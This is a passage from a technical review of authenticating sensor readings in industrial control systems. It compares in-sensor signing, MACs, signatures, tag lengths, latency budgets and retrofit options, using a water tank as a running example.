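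The design trusts the sensor, its connection on the circuit board, and the firmware that sets it up. It does not cover physical attacks on the board or manipulation of the measured quantity.

The counter also shows the order of the readings but not their age. An attacker who controls the software could collect genuine packets and deliver each one five minutes late. If the tank's level is rising by 2 mm a second, the controller would be working with a value 60 cm too low, and every check would succeed. Noori and Shepherd leave a limit on the age of readings to future work. The counter can also run out. At 100 readings a second, a 32-bit counter lasts about 497 days before the system would need a restart, which is awkward for a plant that runs for years between shutdowns.

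The design would need further work before a plant could use it. The prototype's two cipher engines are in the same chip, so they share a fixed key and the random number E without having to communicate. The tank's instrument and controller are separate devices, so they would need a secure way to agree on a new E after each restart. The prototype also handles only one sensor, and its packets carry no sensor identifier. With several instruments, each would need its own counter and an authenticated identity. Otherwise, an attacker might pass off one tank's level as another's.

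### Signing inside the sensor chip

SensorGuard-RV trusts the few centimetres of bus between the sensor and the dedicated circuit. *SentryBus* (More, Batista and colleagues, 2026) studied how much an attacker on such a bus could hide. The researchers placed a small device between a medical optical sensor and its processor, where it could intercept every reading. When the device passed the readings on unaltered, it added no more than 0.842% to the time each one took and did not change their schedule or contents. A monitor on the processor's side would therefore have very little to notice. The researchers also expect that a replacement sensor that imitates the original faithfully may leave no digital evidence. They have not yet run the attacks and claim no detection rate, but their results so far suggest that monitoring the bus is a poor substitute for signing readings before they reach it.

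Cardes, Bürgel and colleagues (2026), in *In-sensor cryptographic signature generation*, put the sensor, the converter and the signing circuit on a single piece of silicon measuring 3 by 3.8 mm. The chip senses small voltages, and its converter puts out a million bits a second. The chip divides this stream into blocks of 10.24 seconds and computes a hash of each one, a 256-bit fingerprint that changes completely if a single bit of the data changes:

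hash_n = SHA-256(data_n ‖ hash_(n−1) ‖ flag_n)

SHA-256 is a standard hash function. Each hash includes the previous one, so nobody can remove or reorder blocks within a recording without breaking the chain. The flag marks the first block after a reset. The chip then signs the hash with RSA, a long-established signature method:

signature = hash^d mod N

Here d is the secret part of the key, and N is a public 1,024-bit number. Anyone with the public key can reverse the calculation and compare the result with a hash of the data. The chip signs each block twice, first with a key that the user can load and then with one wired into the silicon. The first signature takes less than half a second.

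To test the chip, Cardes and colleagues recorded the electrical activity of heart muscle cells in a dish. Just before starting, they loaded the latest entry of a public blockchain into the chip as the starting value for the first hash, so they must have made the recording after that entry existed. They published the signatures of two consecutive blocks on the same blockchain, which shows that the recording was finished by then. These two times place the recording between 14:34 and 14:40 on 6 August 2021. A plant could do this without a blockchain by having the controller send the sensor a fresh random number to include in the hash. Any signature containing that number would have to be newer than the request.

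A chip that proves the origin of a recording may sign too slowly for a controller. The data can leave the chip immediately, but the signature for a block may arrive almost 11 seconds after the block's first measurement. A controller with a one-second cycle would have acted on that measurement about ten times by then. In the tank, the level would have moved by about 2 cm, which is harmless, but a fast chemical reaction tolerates less delay. Shorter blocks would reduce the delay. Cardes and colleagues calculate that modern chips could sign 60 blocks a second, even at the data rates of live video.

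The prototype is also some way from secure. It cannot generate its own keys, so its designers know them and could sign fake data. It has no protection against someone taking the chip apart to extract a key, and it prepares the hashes for signing in a simplified way that Cardes and colleagues call unsuitable for critical use. The signing circuit takes up a comparatively large part of the chip, partly because the 180-nanometre manufacturing process packs digital logic loosely. The main article does not give the circuit's exact area or power consumption, so it is unclear whether a current loop could power such a circuit.

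*Hash-Based Message Authentication Code with a Reverse Fuzzy Extractor* (2025) gives a better indication of size. It describes a design from Ritsumeikan University in Japan for an image sensor that adds a MAC to each image. The sensor derives its key from tiny manufacturing differences between its pixels, an example of a physically unclonable function (PUF), so it doesn't have to store the key. The circuit would occupy an estimated 0.86 mm² in the same 180-nanometre technology, less than 5% of the pixel area of a two-megapixel sensor. The sensor outputs the image without delay, and the MAC follows one line of pixels later.

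The engineers designed the circuit for cars. When they simulated an attack on the link between camera and computer, a neural network mistook a stop sign for a 60 km/h speed limit in all 50 altered images. The same protection would be useful for the cameras that inspect a plant's products. However, the circuit's area is an estimate from design software, and nobody has yet built the circuit into a finished sensor.

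A typical process sensor is much simpler than a camera and often contains hardly any digital logic. As Erik Wood of the chip maker Infineon says in Semiconductor Engineering's *How Secure Are Analog Circuits?*, the first step is to make the sensor smart enough to perform a cryptographic operation. In *Trustworthy and Privacy-Aware Sensing for Internet of Things*, Haider and Rinner (2018) argue against adding a trusted platform module (TPM), the security chip found in most office computers, because they consider it too expensive for small sensors and it does not protect against physical attacks.

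Haider and Rinner also describe two cameras with TPMs from earlier work by Rinner's group. The first signed groups of images on its main processor, which reduced its frame rate by only half an image per second. The second signed in the sensing unit and ran at nine small images per second. The second camera also used a privacy filter, so the difference in speed isn't due only to where each camera signed.

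Putting the converter and the signing circuit on the same chip helps most when the transducer is on it too. For image sensors made of several stacked chips, Cardes and colleagues recommend signing on the chip that contains the converter. An attacker would then have to separate the chips in a cleanroom and feed in thousands of analogue signals through microscopic contacts. Signing at the converter protects a pressure transmitter less, because its diaphragm may be connected to the electronics by only four wires. Someone who opens the housing can reach all of them with ordinary tools.

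### Signing before the converter

Some researchers have tried to protect the analogue signal as well. Barua and Al Faruque call encrypting the signal before it enters the transducer the "ultimate" solution. This probably would not work for the tank, because the signal entering the transducer is water pressure, which cannot be encrypted. Protecting the wire that follows the transducer is more practical.

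Chenet, Savino and Di Carlo (2022), in *Using Analog Scrambling Circuits for Automotive Sensor Integrity and Authenticity*, designed a circuit of this kind for car sensors. It sits in the same package as the sensor and adds a secret voltage to the sensor's signal. The secret comes from an accidental manufacturing error in an amplifier, which differs from one part to the next. A transistor then produces a second voltage that rises exponentially with the sum:

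signature ∝ exp(a · (secret + signal))

where a is a constant. The signal and the signature travel to the control unit on separate wires, and each needs its own converter channel. The control unit knows the secret, recomputes the signature and compares the two.

Noise prevents an exact match, so Chenet and colleagues allowed a difference of up to 31.6 millivolts. In their simulation, the check caught a false signal once it shifted the reading by about 47 millivolts, on a scale from 0.5 to 4.5 volts. If the tank's level sensor used the same scale, that shift would be an error of about 6 cm.

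The circuit is far weaker than a digital signature and would at best deter casual tampering with a cable. Chenet and colleagues compare it to the discrete logarithm problem, which underlies several cryptographic methods, but that problem is hard only for whole numbers in modular arithmetic. Anyone with a computer can undo an ordinary exponential by taking its logarithm. Chenet and colleagues claim only that inversion is hard without powerful digital computation, which any attacker with a laptop has. The signature also contains no counter or time stamp, so an attacker who recorded both wires could replay them together. Chenet and colleagues simulated the circuit but did not build it, and they say the stability of the signature is an open question.

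Lorenz and colleagues check the sensor's identity instead. They send alternating currents of several frequencies through the sensor and compare its responses with a record made before installation. In laboratory tests on four models of temperature sensor, the method never mistook one model for another, and it wrongly rejected the genuine sensor in 2.9% of attempts on average. It was much worse at telling apart two sensors of the same model, accepting the wrong sensor in 1.7% of attempts for one model and 94.3% for another. The room temperature stayed within about half a degree during the tests, which would be unusual in a plant. The method could reveal that someone has replaced a sensor with a different type, but it does not authenticate the readings between checks. Continuous checks of the analogue signal, including some that use PUFs, need different techniques.

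### Matching the signing point to the attacker

The right signing point depends on how far towards the water an attacker can reach. An engineer can work it out separately for each important measurement:

1. **Start with the readings where a false value could do the most damage.** Signing the rest can wait.
2. **Find the earliest point at which the attacker could change the value.** For an intruder on the control network, this is the network connection of the input card. For someone who can reach the cable, it is the current loop, and for malware in a digital instrument, it is the instrument's memory.
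3. **Sign just before that point.** An input card that signs every reading is enough against the network intruder. Tampering with the cable calls for an instrument that signs internally and has a digital output. Malware in the instrument calls for separate signing hardware, as in SensorGuard-RV. If the attacker might open the instrument and reach its internal bus, the signature has to come from the chip that contains the converter.
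4. **Decide which device checks the signature.** If the attacker could take over the controller, a separate device also has to check the readings. It should check digital signatures, since the controller could forge MACs.
5. **Check that the hardware can cope.** The signing circuit has to fit the instrument's power supply, and verification has to finish within the control cycle. If it doesn't, sign at the next point along the path and protect the exposed stretch in another way, such as a locked cabinet or a steel conduit.
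6. **Stop if the attacker can act before the converter.** No signature helps there, and the money is better spent on a second sensor with a different modality.

The most likely threat to the tank is an attacker on the network, and a signing input card deals with that at a moderate cost. If contractors regularly work unsupervised near the cable, a digital transmitter that signs its own readings is worth considering. A signing circuit inside the sensor chip would be hard to justify for a water tank, since anyone able to open the transmitter could also reach the diaphragm's wires.

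## Choosing an authentication method that fits the control cycle

A controller has to finish checking signed readings before it acts on them. The tank's controller has a full second for each cycle, which is usually enough time to check a digital signature on every reading. Equipment that reacts within milliseconds generally has to use message authentication codes (MACs), which are hundreds of times faster to check but let anyone who holds the key forge a reading.

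The most detailed timing measurements come from digital power substations rather than process plants. Substations operate much faster than almost any chemical process, so a method fast enough for a substation should be fast enough for a distillation column, provided the plant's devices and network are no slower than the substation's.

### Why fast loops use MACs

In a digital substation, a device called a merging unit digitizes the current and voltage on the power lines and publishes each sample on the network, where the substation's protection relays receive it. Engineers call these messages sampled values. They are multicast, so one message, or frame, goes to many receivers at once.

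The relays have to meet two time limits. At 4,000 frames a second, a new frame arrives every 250 microseconds, and a relay that takes longer than that to process each one falls further and further behind. The fastest standard stream has 96,000 frames a second, which leaves about 10.4 microseconds for each. Total delay is also limited, to about 3 milliseconds for protection messages and 1 or 2 milliseconds for some commands.

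Tefek, Esiner and colleagues (2023), in *Caching-based Multicast Message Authentication in Time-critical Industrial Control Systems*, timed both methods on one core of a BeagleBoard-X15, a cheap single-board computer. Checking a signature made with ECDSA, a widely used algorithm, took 2,500 microseconds, while checking a MAC took 4 microseconds. A relay with this processor could check 400 signatures a second, a tenth of what a stream of 4,000 frames a second needs.

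IEC 62351-6, the international security standard for these messages, recommended RSA signatures in its 2007 edition. Tests then showed that checking one signature took several milliseconds, so the 2020 edition recommends two MACs instead: HMAC-SHA-256, which uses a hash function, and AES-GMAC, which uses the AES cipher.

These checks fit much more easily into a process plant's control cycle. Suppose a controller reads 100 instruments once a second and is as fast as the BeagleBoard. Checking 100 signatures would take a quarter of each cycle, and checking 100 MACs would take 0.4 milliseconds. But an equally fast robot controller with a one-millisecond cycle could not check even one signature in time.

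### What a shared key gives away

Multicast makes the weakness of MACs worse. If all the receivers share one group key, any of them can produce valid tags and pose as the merging unit. *Cyber Attacks Detection, Prevention, and Source Localization in Digital Substation Communication* (Cibin, Mulder and colleagues, 2025) lists this among the remaining weaknesses of the standard's approach. *Robust Multicast Origin Authentication in MACsec and CANsec for Automotive Scenarios* (2025) finds the same problem in cars, where two existing security protocols cannot prove which device sent a multicast message.

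Giving each receiver its own key would solve this, but the sender would have to compute a separate tag for each one. At 4 microseconds per tag, computing tags for 50 receivers would take 200 of the 250 microseconds between frames, and the tags would add 800 bytes to every frame.

A scheme called TESLA avoids this by revealing keys late. The sender picks a random number and hashes it over and over, which produces a chain of keys in which each key is the hash of the next:

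C_(i−1) = H(C_i)

Every receiver gets C_0 at the start, and the sender then uses C_1, C_2 and so on. Nobody can run the hash backwards, so a receiver can't work out a key before the sender reveals it. Once the sender reveals the key, the receiver hashes it to confirm that it belongs to the chain, then checks the message that arrived earlier. By then the key has expired and can't be used for forging. The sender's and receivers' clocks have to agree roughly, and the receiver always has to wait. Tefek and colleagues put the wait at 250 microseconds or more at 4,000 messages a second, even under ideal conditions. In the tank, a one-second wait would correspond to 2 mm of water, so TESLA would suit slow processes quite well.

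Tefek and colleagues' own method, CMMA, removes the verification delay for messages that the sender can predict. The sender lists the likely next messages, combines their hashes into a single value and sends that value ahead with a TESLA tag. When an event occurs, it sends the actual message, the few hashes that link it to the earlier value, and the key. The receiver can check these within microseconds. With 32 possible messages, the preparation took 210 to 250 microseconds, just within the interval between frames. The proof would be about 256 bytes if all 32 were equally likely.

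CMMA works best for messages such as "breaker open", which are easy to predict because they have few possible values. Most measurements are harder to predict, though a tank level is easier because it changes slowly. But a slow control loop has little need for CMMA's speed.

Most process instruments are easier to authenticate than a merging unit because they report to only one or two devices. A level transmitter could share one key with the controller and another with an independent monitor, and send two tags with each reading. An intruder who took over the controller could then not forge readings to the monitor. This gives the plant much of the benefit of a signature and requires only one extra MAC per reading.

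### How much time the MAC takes

In *A Lightweight and Post-Quantum Secure Framework for IEC 61869-9 Sampled Value Communication*, Hussain, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) measured the delay for all eight standard types of sampled-value stream. They used one Raspberry Pi computer as the merging unit and another as the relay, connected through a network switch. A laptop distributed the keys, using a method meant to withstand quantum computers. The researchers deliberately chose modest hardware because a method that works on it should also work on better equipment.

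They compared the standard's two MACs with BLAKE2s, which is based on a newer hash function, and Chaskey-12, which uses only additions, rotations and bitwise comparisons and suits small processors. They also tested Chaskey-12 compiled for speed, with the algorithm unchanged. The table gives times in microseconds. The last column gives the sender's total time with the optimised Chaskey-12, from when the measurement is in digital form until the finished frame reaches the network port.

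| Samples per second | Samples per frame | Time between frames | HMAC | AES-GMAC | Optimised Chaskey-12 | Sender's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1 | 250 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 71.9 |
| 4,800 | 1 | 208 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 71.9 |
| 4,800 | 2 | 417 | 10.0 | 5.6 | 0.7 | 84.3 |
| 5,760 | 1 | 174 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 71.9 |
| 12,800 | 8 | 625 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 151.8 |
| 14,400 | 6 | 417 | 11.6 | 8.2 | 1.6 | 126.0 |
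| 15,360 | 8 | 521 | 12.4 | 9.5 | 2.1 | 151.8 |
| 96,000 | 1 | 10.4 | 9.8 | 4.9 | 0.5 | 71.9 |

Optimised Chaskey-12 was about 95% faster than HMAC on the smallest messages, 83% faster on the largest, and roughly 90% faster on average. Most of the gain came from the algorithm, as the compiler settings saved only 7% on small messages and 25% on large ones. BLAKE2s took 2.7 microseconds on small messages, between Chaskey-12 and HMAC, and was no faster than AES-GMAC on the largest.

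The 90% figure probably overstates Chaskey-12's advantage. HMAC took 9.8 microseconds for 120 bytes and only 2.6 microseconds more for 775 bytes, so nearly all of its time was fixed overhead per message. Some of that overhead is inherent in HMAC, but some may come from OpenSSL, the general-purpose software library that ran the standard's two MACs, whereas Chaskey-12 ran as a small separate program.

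The choice of MAC also matters little, because computing the tag takes under 1% of the sender's 71.9 microseconds. Almost all the rest is spent building the frame and passing it to the network, much as fetching the data took most of the time in SensorGuard-RV. With HMAC, the total would be about 81 microseconds, which is still short enough for seven of the eight streams. The 96,000-sample stream would fail on this hardware even without a MAC.

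A faster MAC is more useful to a relay that follows many streams. With ten streams of 4,000 frames, HMAC would take up 39% of the Raspberry Pi's time and optimised Chaskey-12 would take up 2%. However, the published totals cover only the sender. The MAC times are also averages over 100,000 runs, but a protection system has to meet its deadline in the worst case.

Hussain and colleagues save further work by leaving the unchanging parts of each frame out of the tag. The MAC covers only the sample counter and the measurements, and the relay compares the rest, including the stream's name, with stored values. If two streams share a key, an attacker could relabel a frame from one as a frame from the other, and its tag would still be valid. A plant that uses this method should give each instrument its own key or include the instrument's identity in the tag.

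### Replay and missing messages

A MAC shows who made a message but not when. Herath, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Real-Time Mitigation Techniques for Cyber Security in IEC 61850*, demonstrated this on a substation testbed at Virginia Tech. They used GOOSE messages, which carry equipment states and commands such as "open the breaker", rather than sampled values. Each message has a status number, which goes up when something changes, and a sequence number, which goes up with every repetition.

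The researchers tested an AES-GMAC check alone, rules about these numbers and their timing alone, and both together. They ran four attacks: replaying an old message, impersonating the sender with a false message that carries the right next numbers, flooding the network with 1,000 false messages a second, and dropping genuine messages.

| Attack | MAC alone | Sequence rules alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
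| Replay | Misses it | Stop it | Stop it |
| Masquerade | Stops it | Miss it | Stop it |
| Flooding | Stops it | Lose track and reject genuine messages too | Stop it |
| Dropped messages | Misses them | Detect the gap but cannot fill it | Detect the gap but cannot fill it |

The MAC check took 0.38 milliseconds on average and 0.64 at most, the rules took 0.25 and 0.40, and the combination took 0.54 and 0.88. All fit the 3-millisecond limit for urgent GOOSE messages. They would be too slow for sampled values, because software that needs 0.38 milliseconds per message can check only about 2,600 messages a second. Hussain and colleagues' AES-GMAC was roughly 75 times faster, probably because Herath and colleagues passed every message through a simulated network and a separate control program. Timings from one test setup are therefore a poor guide to timings from another, even when the algorithm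 is the same.

Sampled values are particularly vulnerable to replay because their counter returns to zero every second. A frame recorded an hour ago can have the same count as the current one, so its tag has to cover something that doesn't repeat, such as the time or a longer counter. Cibin and colleagues also describe an attack that exploits the replay check. The standard requires a relay to reject any count lower than the last one it accepted, so if a single false frame with a high count gets through, the relay rejects genuine frames until the counter resets.

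A counter alone also does not reveal that a whole stream is running late, the gap that SensorGuard-RV left open. There are three common remedies:

- **A time stamp inside the tag** lets the controller reject anything too old. Both clocks have to be right, and the time signal itself becomes a target.
- **A fresh random number from the controller**, which the instrument includes in its tag, works here just as it would for a signing chip. It needs a message in each direction for every reading.
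- **Comparing the counter with the controller's clock** works when readings come at fixed intervals and the counter never resets. If the tank's transmitter sends one reading a second, a stream that is five minutes late will be 300 counts behind. The instrument sends no extra data, but an ordinary quartz clock can drift by a few seconds a day, so the controller has to correct for that.

Cibin and colleagues refine the third idea. Their method learns the normal pattern of delays in a stream and, when two frames are marked with the same position in it, keeps the one whose arrival time fits the pattern better. The method needs no key, and they tested it on three setups, including one with industrial equipment at the Belgian grid operator Elia. An attacker with special hardware might be able to imitate the timing, so the method complements a MAC but doesn't replace one.

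Nothing in this list ensures that messages arrive. Herath and colleagues suggest redundant network paths for this problem, and the controller also needs a safe response to a gap in its readings.

### How long the tag needs to be

An attacker without the key can only guess. A tag of n bits has 2^n possible values, so at r guesses a second the average time to a correct guess is

time = 2^n / r

| Tag length | At 4,000 guesses a second | At one guess a second |
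|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 16 seconds | 18 hours |
| 32 bits | 12 days | 136 years |
| 64 bits | 146 million years | 585 billion years |

An attacker can guess tags only as fast as the receiver checks messages. If the tank's controller checks only one message a second, a 32-bit tag protects it about as well as a 44-bit tag would protect a relay. A 64-bit tag is ample for both.

Recommendations to use 128 bits mainly concern keys. An attacker can test guesses at a key offline, on as many computers as they can afford, but can test a guessed tag only by sending it to the plant. The key should therefore be 128 bits long even where the tag is shorter.

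Guessing is also easy to notice. If an alarm goes off after 100 wrong tags, an attacker guessing 32-bit tags has about a 1 in 43 million chance of getting one accepted before it sounds. The controller should raise the alarm but keep accepting valid readings, since an attacker could otherwise cut off a sensor by sending invalid messages in its name.

The harm from one correctly guessed tag depends on the message. Cibin and colleagues point out that overcurrent protection commonly acts only after about 200 milliseconds of high readings, or 800 consecutive frames. A single false sample would therefore achieve nothing. Commands need longer tags than individual readings because one false command to open a breaker might be enough to cause harm.

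### Saving space with shorter tags

A full 16-byte tag on a two-byte level reading makes the message nine times as long. The extra length hardly matters on a modern wired network, but it does on a slow radio link or in a battery-powered sensor. Li, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Cumulative Message Authentication Codes for Resource-Constrained IoT Networks*, estimated the effect for Sigfox, a long-range, low-power radio network. With six-byte messages, a two-byte tag shortened the sensor's service life by about 10% and a 16-byte tag by about 45%.

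Truncation is the simplest way to save space. The sender computes a full tag but transmits only the first part. The receiver can still check each message immediately, and losing one message doesn't affect the others, but a shorter tag is easier for an attacker to guess, as the table above shows.

Aggregation keeps the full-strength tag but shares it among several messages. The sender combines the tags of, for example, 16 readings into one by XOR, an operation that compares two strings of bits and writes a 1 wherever they differ. It sends only the combined tag, which adds an average of one byte per reading. The receiver can't check the first reading until the sixteenth arrives, and if one goes missing, it can't check any of them. On a link that loses 4.8% of its messages at random, more than half of the groups of 16 would be incomplete.

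Real losses are less regular. Wagner, Serror and colleagues (2023), in *When and How to Aggregate Message Authentication Codes on Lossy Channels?*, used recorded radio traffic from a production hall of 3,600 square metres, where 4.79% of about 58,000 messages were lost over eight hours. The losses came mostly in short bursts, which spoiled a few groups and left the others complete. Simple aggregation carried more verified data than any other scheme they tried.

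They recommend aggregation for short messages when losses are below about 10%, and found that group size matters more than the choice of scheme. Their figures come from simulations that replayed recorded losses. *MAC Aggregation over Lossy Channels in DTLS 1.3* (Wagner, Heye and colleagues, 2025) later tested the idea on real embedded devices using DTLS 1.3, a standard internet security protocol. Aggregation raised the amount of useful data by up to 50% and cut the energy for sending short messages by up to 17%.

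A progressive MAC gives each reading some protection immediately and the rest over the next few messages. Li and colleagues' version, CuMAC, cuts the full tag of each reading into pieces. With four pieces of four bytes each, the tag that travels with reading i is

t_i = σ_i[1] ⊕ σ_(i−1)[2] ⊕ σ_(i−2)[3] ⊕ σ_(i−3)[4]

where σ_i[1] is the first piece of reading i's full tag and ⊕ stands for XOR. Each reading starts with the protection of a 32-bit tag and reaches 128 bits three messages later. Li and colleagues tested CuMAC in a simulation and on the internal network of a real car. They also built a variant that predicts future messages and sends pieces of their tags in advance, which removes the delay whenever the prediction is right.

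Lost messages can undo this protection. Wagner, Bauer and Henze (2022), in *Take a Bite of the Reality Sandwich*, showed that losing two messages close together leaves everything between them unprotected. In the four-piece example, the two can be up to four messages apart. An attacker who can jam a radio link could cause such losses on purpose, and they would look like ordinary interference.

Their remedy, R2-D2, spreads the pieces unevenly. One pattern puts them in the current message and in the first, fourth and sixth after it. Each pair of these positions is a different distance apart, so a single lost message can remove at most one piece of any other reading's protection. The full 128 bits then arrive after six further messages instead of three. R2-D2 also varies the pattern secretly and can reserve part of each tag for the current message alone. With one-byte tags and 9.1% losses, about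 10% of messages were left unprotected, compared with 73% under the older schemes.

It is less clear how much computing time R2-D2 needs. The 2022 paper describes it as about as fast as existing progressive schemes. In the 2023 comparison, by some of the same researchers, it took around 2.7 to 3.4 times as long as a plain MAC on a small processor, while the other schemes added very little time.

All progressive schemes assume that the controller can act on a reading before fully checking it, and recover if the reading turns out to be false. Wagner, Bauer and Henze cite research in which industrial systems tolerated 30 false messages, and in one case more than 100, without serious effects. In the tank, 30 seconds of false readings would let the level drift by about 6 cm. The assumption is much riskier for messages with lasting consequences, such as one that changes an instrument's measuring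 range, so each of these should carry its own full tag.

### Doing the work in advance

Small sensors are often idle between readings, and they can use this time to prepare. Wagner, Serror and colleagues (2022), in *BP-MAC*, designed a MAC that does almost all of its computing before the reading exists. The device stores a secret value for each bit of the message, one for a 0 and one for a 1. It also prepares a mask, which it uses only once. When the reading arrives, the device picks the stored values that match its bits and combines them:

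tag = v_1(m_1) ⊕ v_2(m_2) ⊕ … ⊕ v_L(m_L) ⊕ mask_n

Here m_1 to m_L are the bits of the message and n is a counter that prevents replay. The simplest version needs 512 bytes of stored values for a two-byte reading, and an improved version needs roughly half that.

On a 16-bit processor, BP-MAC took 86 microseconds to compute a tag for a one-byte message, compared with 3.2 milliseconds for UMAC, an established fast method. On a 32-bit processor, BP-MAC was faster only for messages of up to 21 bytes. Its computing time and memory use grow with message length, so it suits single readings better than long reports.

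Even with a special circuit for SHA-256, the same 32-bit processor took about 220 microseconds to compute an HMAC, some 55 times as long as Tefek and colleagues' BeagleBoard. The sensor may well be the slowest part of the chain. BP-MAC also can't be combined with the aggregation described above. Because it handles each bit separately, an attacker could swap bits between two messages in a group without changing the combined tag.

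### Working out a latency budget

Substation engineers divide the path from measurement to breaker into stages and add up the time for each, as in *An Advanced Cyber-Physical System Security Testbed for Substation Automation* (2025). A process plant can do the same:

total = t_tag + t_line + d · T + t_check + t_control

The total delay is the sum of the time to compute the tag or signature, the time to send all the data, the time spent waiting for later messages (the number of messages, d, multiplied by the interval between them, T), the time to check everything, and the time to run the control program. This total has to be shorter than the control cycle for the controller to read, check and act within one cycle. Each figure should be the worst case, measured on the plant's own equipment.

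Suppose ten instruments share an old serial line that carries 9,600 bits a second, and the controller reads each instrument once a second. Every byte takes up ten bits on such a line. The checking times are those of the BeagleBoard, and the figures marked with an asterisk are assumptions.

| Stage | 8-byte MAC tag | 64-byte signature |
|---|---|---|
| Instruments compute the tag or signature, all at once | 1 ms* | 200 ms* |
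| Line carries ten requests and readings, 18 bytes each* | 188 ms | 188 ms |
| Line carries ten tags or signatures, each with a 4-byte counter | 125 ms | 708 ms |
| Controller waits for later messages | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Controller checks ten readings | 0.04 ms | 25 ms |
| Control program runs and sets the outputs | 50 ms* | 50 ms* |
| **Total** | **364 ms** | **1,171 ms** |

The MAC fits comfortably into the one-second cycle, but the signature doesn't, mainly because the line is so slow. On a 100-megabit network, sending the data would take well under a millisecond, and the signature would fit too, at about 275 milliseconds.

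A plant that has to keep the serial line can still get some of the benefits of signatures. Each instrument could send a MAC with every reading and, once a minute, a signature covering the last 60 readings. If the ten instruments took turns, the line would carry one signature every six seconds, and each signature would add about 67 milliseconds to the cycle in which it is sent. An independent monitor could then detect a controller that had been altering the readings, though up to a minute late.

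## Adding authentication to an existing plant and managing its keys

Instruments in many existing plants can neither compute a tag nor fit one in their messages, although the latency budget assumed they could do both. The owner of such a plant has to add equipment, change firmware or replace instruments. Someone also has to manage the keys for as long as the plant runs, and a mistake with a key can stop the plant even when there is no attack.

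### What most plants have now

The tank's current loop transmits a level of 3 m only as a current of 13.6 milliamperes, so there is no message to sign. Many newer transmitters also send a slow digital signal called HART over the same two wires, but plants use it mostly for settings and diagnostics, and it has no authentication.

Fieldbuses are digital networks that carry messages between instruments and controllers. Older protocols such as Modbus and Profibus end each message with a cyclic redundancy check (CRC), a checksum used to detect damage from electrical noise. The formula is public, so an intruder who alters a reading can compute the matching checksum.

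Plants also have few opportunities to upgrade. CISA's *Adapting Zero Trust Principles to Operational Technology* (2026) describes equipment that runs almost continuously and stays in service for decades. A retrofit that needs no shutdown is therefore attractive even if it offers weaker protection.

### A box beside the sensor

The least intrusive retrofit leaves the instrument and the controller's input wiring unchanged. *Sensor sentinel computing device*, a patent from Sandia Corporation, a US national laboratory, originated in nuclear inspections, where inspectors wanted to use a plant's own sensors without having to trust its operator. After Stuxnet, operators also had reason to distrust their own controllers.

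The box taps the wires from one or more sensors and computes a validation signal from the readings. It sends this signal to a spare input on the PLC, which forwards it to a database with the ordinary readings. The database repeats the calculation and compares the results. If malware in the PLC had changed the tank's level reading before forwarding it, the results would differ, and the database could alert the staff or halt the process. A tamper-indicating case protects the box, and a security chip can hold its key.

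The patent also allows validation signals that need no key, such as the ratio of two readings. Malware that knew the calculation could falsify both signals consistently, so only a keyed version would stop a well-informed attacker. Even with a key, the box's numbers may differ from the PLC's in the last digit because each has its own converter. The box must therefore send its own reading in protected form so that the database can allow a small tolerance.

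Because the sensor's signal still goes straight to the PLC, the box adds no delay to the control loop. But the PLC acts on each reading before the database checks it, so the box can expose a false value but can't prevent the first wrong valve movement. If the signal instead passed through the box to the PLC, a broken box could cut the sensor off.

Sandia later built a related junction box that gives inspectors an authenticated copy of a plant's data. Thomas, Hymel and colleagues describe an extended trial at the Westinghouse Springfields nuclear fuel plant in *Field Trial of the Enhanced Data Authentication System (EDAS)*. The hardware, a custom circuit board combined with an ordinary single-board computer, copied digital data from the plant's instruments, so the trial is only indirect evidence for current loops.

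Poland and DeRoller's *Authenticated Sensor Interface Device for Securing Sensors and Data Transmission* describes a similar device designed at Savannah River National Laboratory. The paper covers a prototype for a digital weighing scale and plans for modules that read 4–20 milliampere loops. One-way links called data diodes prevent anyone who receives the data from sending anything back to the sensor. If the device malfunctions, a bypass keeps the data flowing, but an attacker who could make the device fail might remove the authentication that way.

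### A keyed value in the checksum field

On a fieldbus, new firmware can put a secret into the checksum that every message already carries. Lotto, Brighente and Conti (2024), in *ACRIC*, compute it as

tag_i = CRC(s, M_i) ⊕ h_i

where M_i is the message, s is a secret starting value that replaces the public one, and h_i is a secret number for one-time use, taken from a chain of hashes. Messages keep their length and format, so devices with the new firmware can share a network with older ones. Links to the older devices remain unprotected, because those devices would treat a keyed checksum as a transmission error.

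The researchers tested the method over Modbus on three commercial controllers from CAREL, a maker of heating and cooling controls. It added about 4 microseconds per message, compared with 371 for a MAC based on the older hash function SHA-1. Part of the difference probably comes from computing some hashes in advance. On a serial line at 9,600 bits a second, the advantage hardly matters, since sending one byte takes about 1,040 microseconds.

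The checksum field is also only 16 bits long in serial Modbus, so a random guess has a 1 in 65,536 chance of being correct. Lotto and colleagues rely on devices that suspend communication after a few failures, but an attacker could exploit that suspension.

A more serious weakness lies in the CRC itself. Lotto and colleagues tested many CRC functions and concluded that a secret starting value protects against attacks that exploit their linearity. It does not. For two messages of equal length that differ by X, a standard CRC always satisfies

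CRC(s, M) ⊕ CRC(s, M ⊕ X) = CRC(0, X)

apart from a fixed public constant in some versions. The right-hand side contains no secret. An intruder who can intercept and alter messages could therefore change a reading and adjust its tag to match, without knowing s or h_i. WEP, the first Wi-Fi encryption standard, had the same flaw. ACRIC makes it harder to invent a message from nothing, but a plant that wants to use the checksum field would do better to fill it with a shortened MAC. The MAC should also cover a counter that both devices keep.

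### Signing only the messages that matter

Some newer fieldbus protocols have room for extra data, which devices that don't support authentication can ignore. In 2017, researchers used this feature on a water-treatment testbed in Singapore that ran EtherNet/IP, a common industrial protocol. They authenticated only the messages that read or wrote process values, about 42% of the traffic. A Raspberry Pi beside each of two PLCs did the computation. MACs would have added about 12% to the total traffic, and digital signatures about 24%.

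Signing each message individually was too slow. The busiest PLC sent and received about 2,300 messages a second, while a Raspberry Pi 3 could sign or verify only about 600. With one signature for every 50 messages, the Pi could handle about 50 times as many messages, but an attack could go unnoticed for at least 60 milliseconds. An Arduino-based PLC with a 16-megahertz processor could not keep up with any of the methods, so such a device would need an external module. The tests covered traffic between controllers, not readings sent from the sensors.

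### Replacing the instruments and protocols

Replacing the transmitter gives the strongest protection, because the new one can sign its own readings and send them over a digital link. Both ends of the link have to support the same secure protocol. Several such protocols have existed for years, including Modbus Security, CIP Security for EtherNet/IP, and OPC Unified Architecture.

Help Net Security's *Why secure OT protocols still struggle to catch on* summarises a guide that CISA published in February 2026 after interviewing plant operators. The operators said that upgrading a component for secure communication can cost as much as the component did originally, sometimes plus licence fees. The cheaper alternative is to keep the old protocol and wrap it with gateways, but these protect less of the path.

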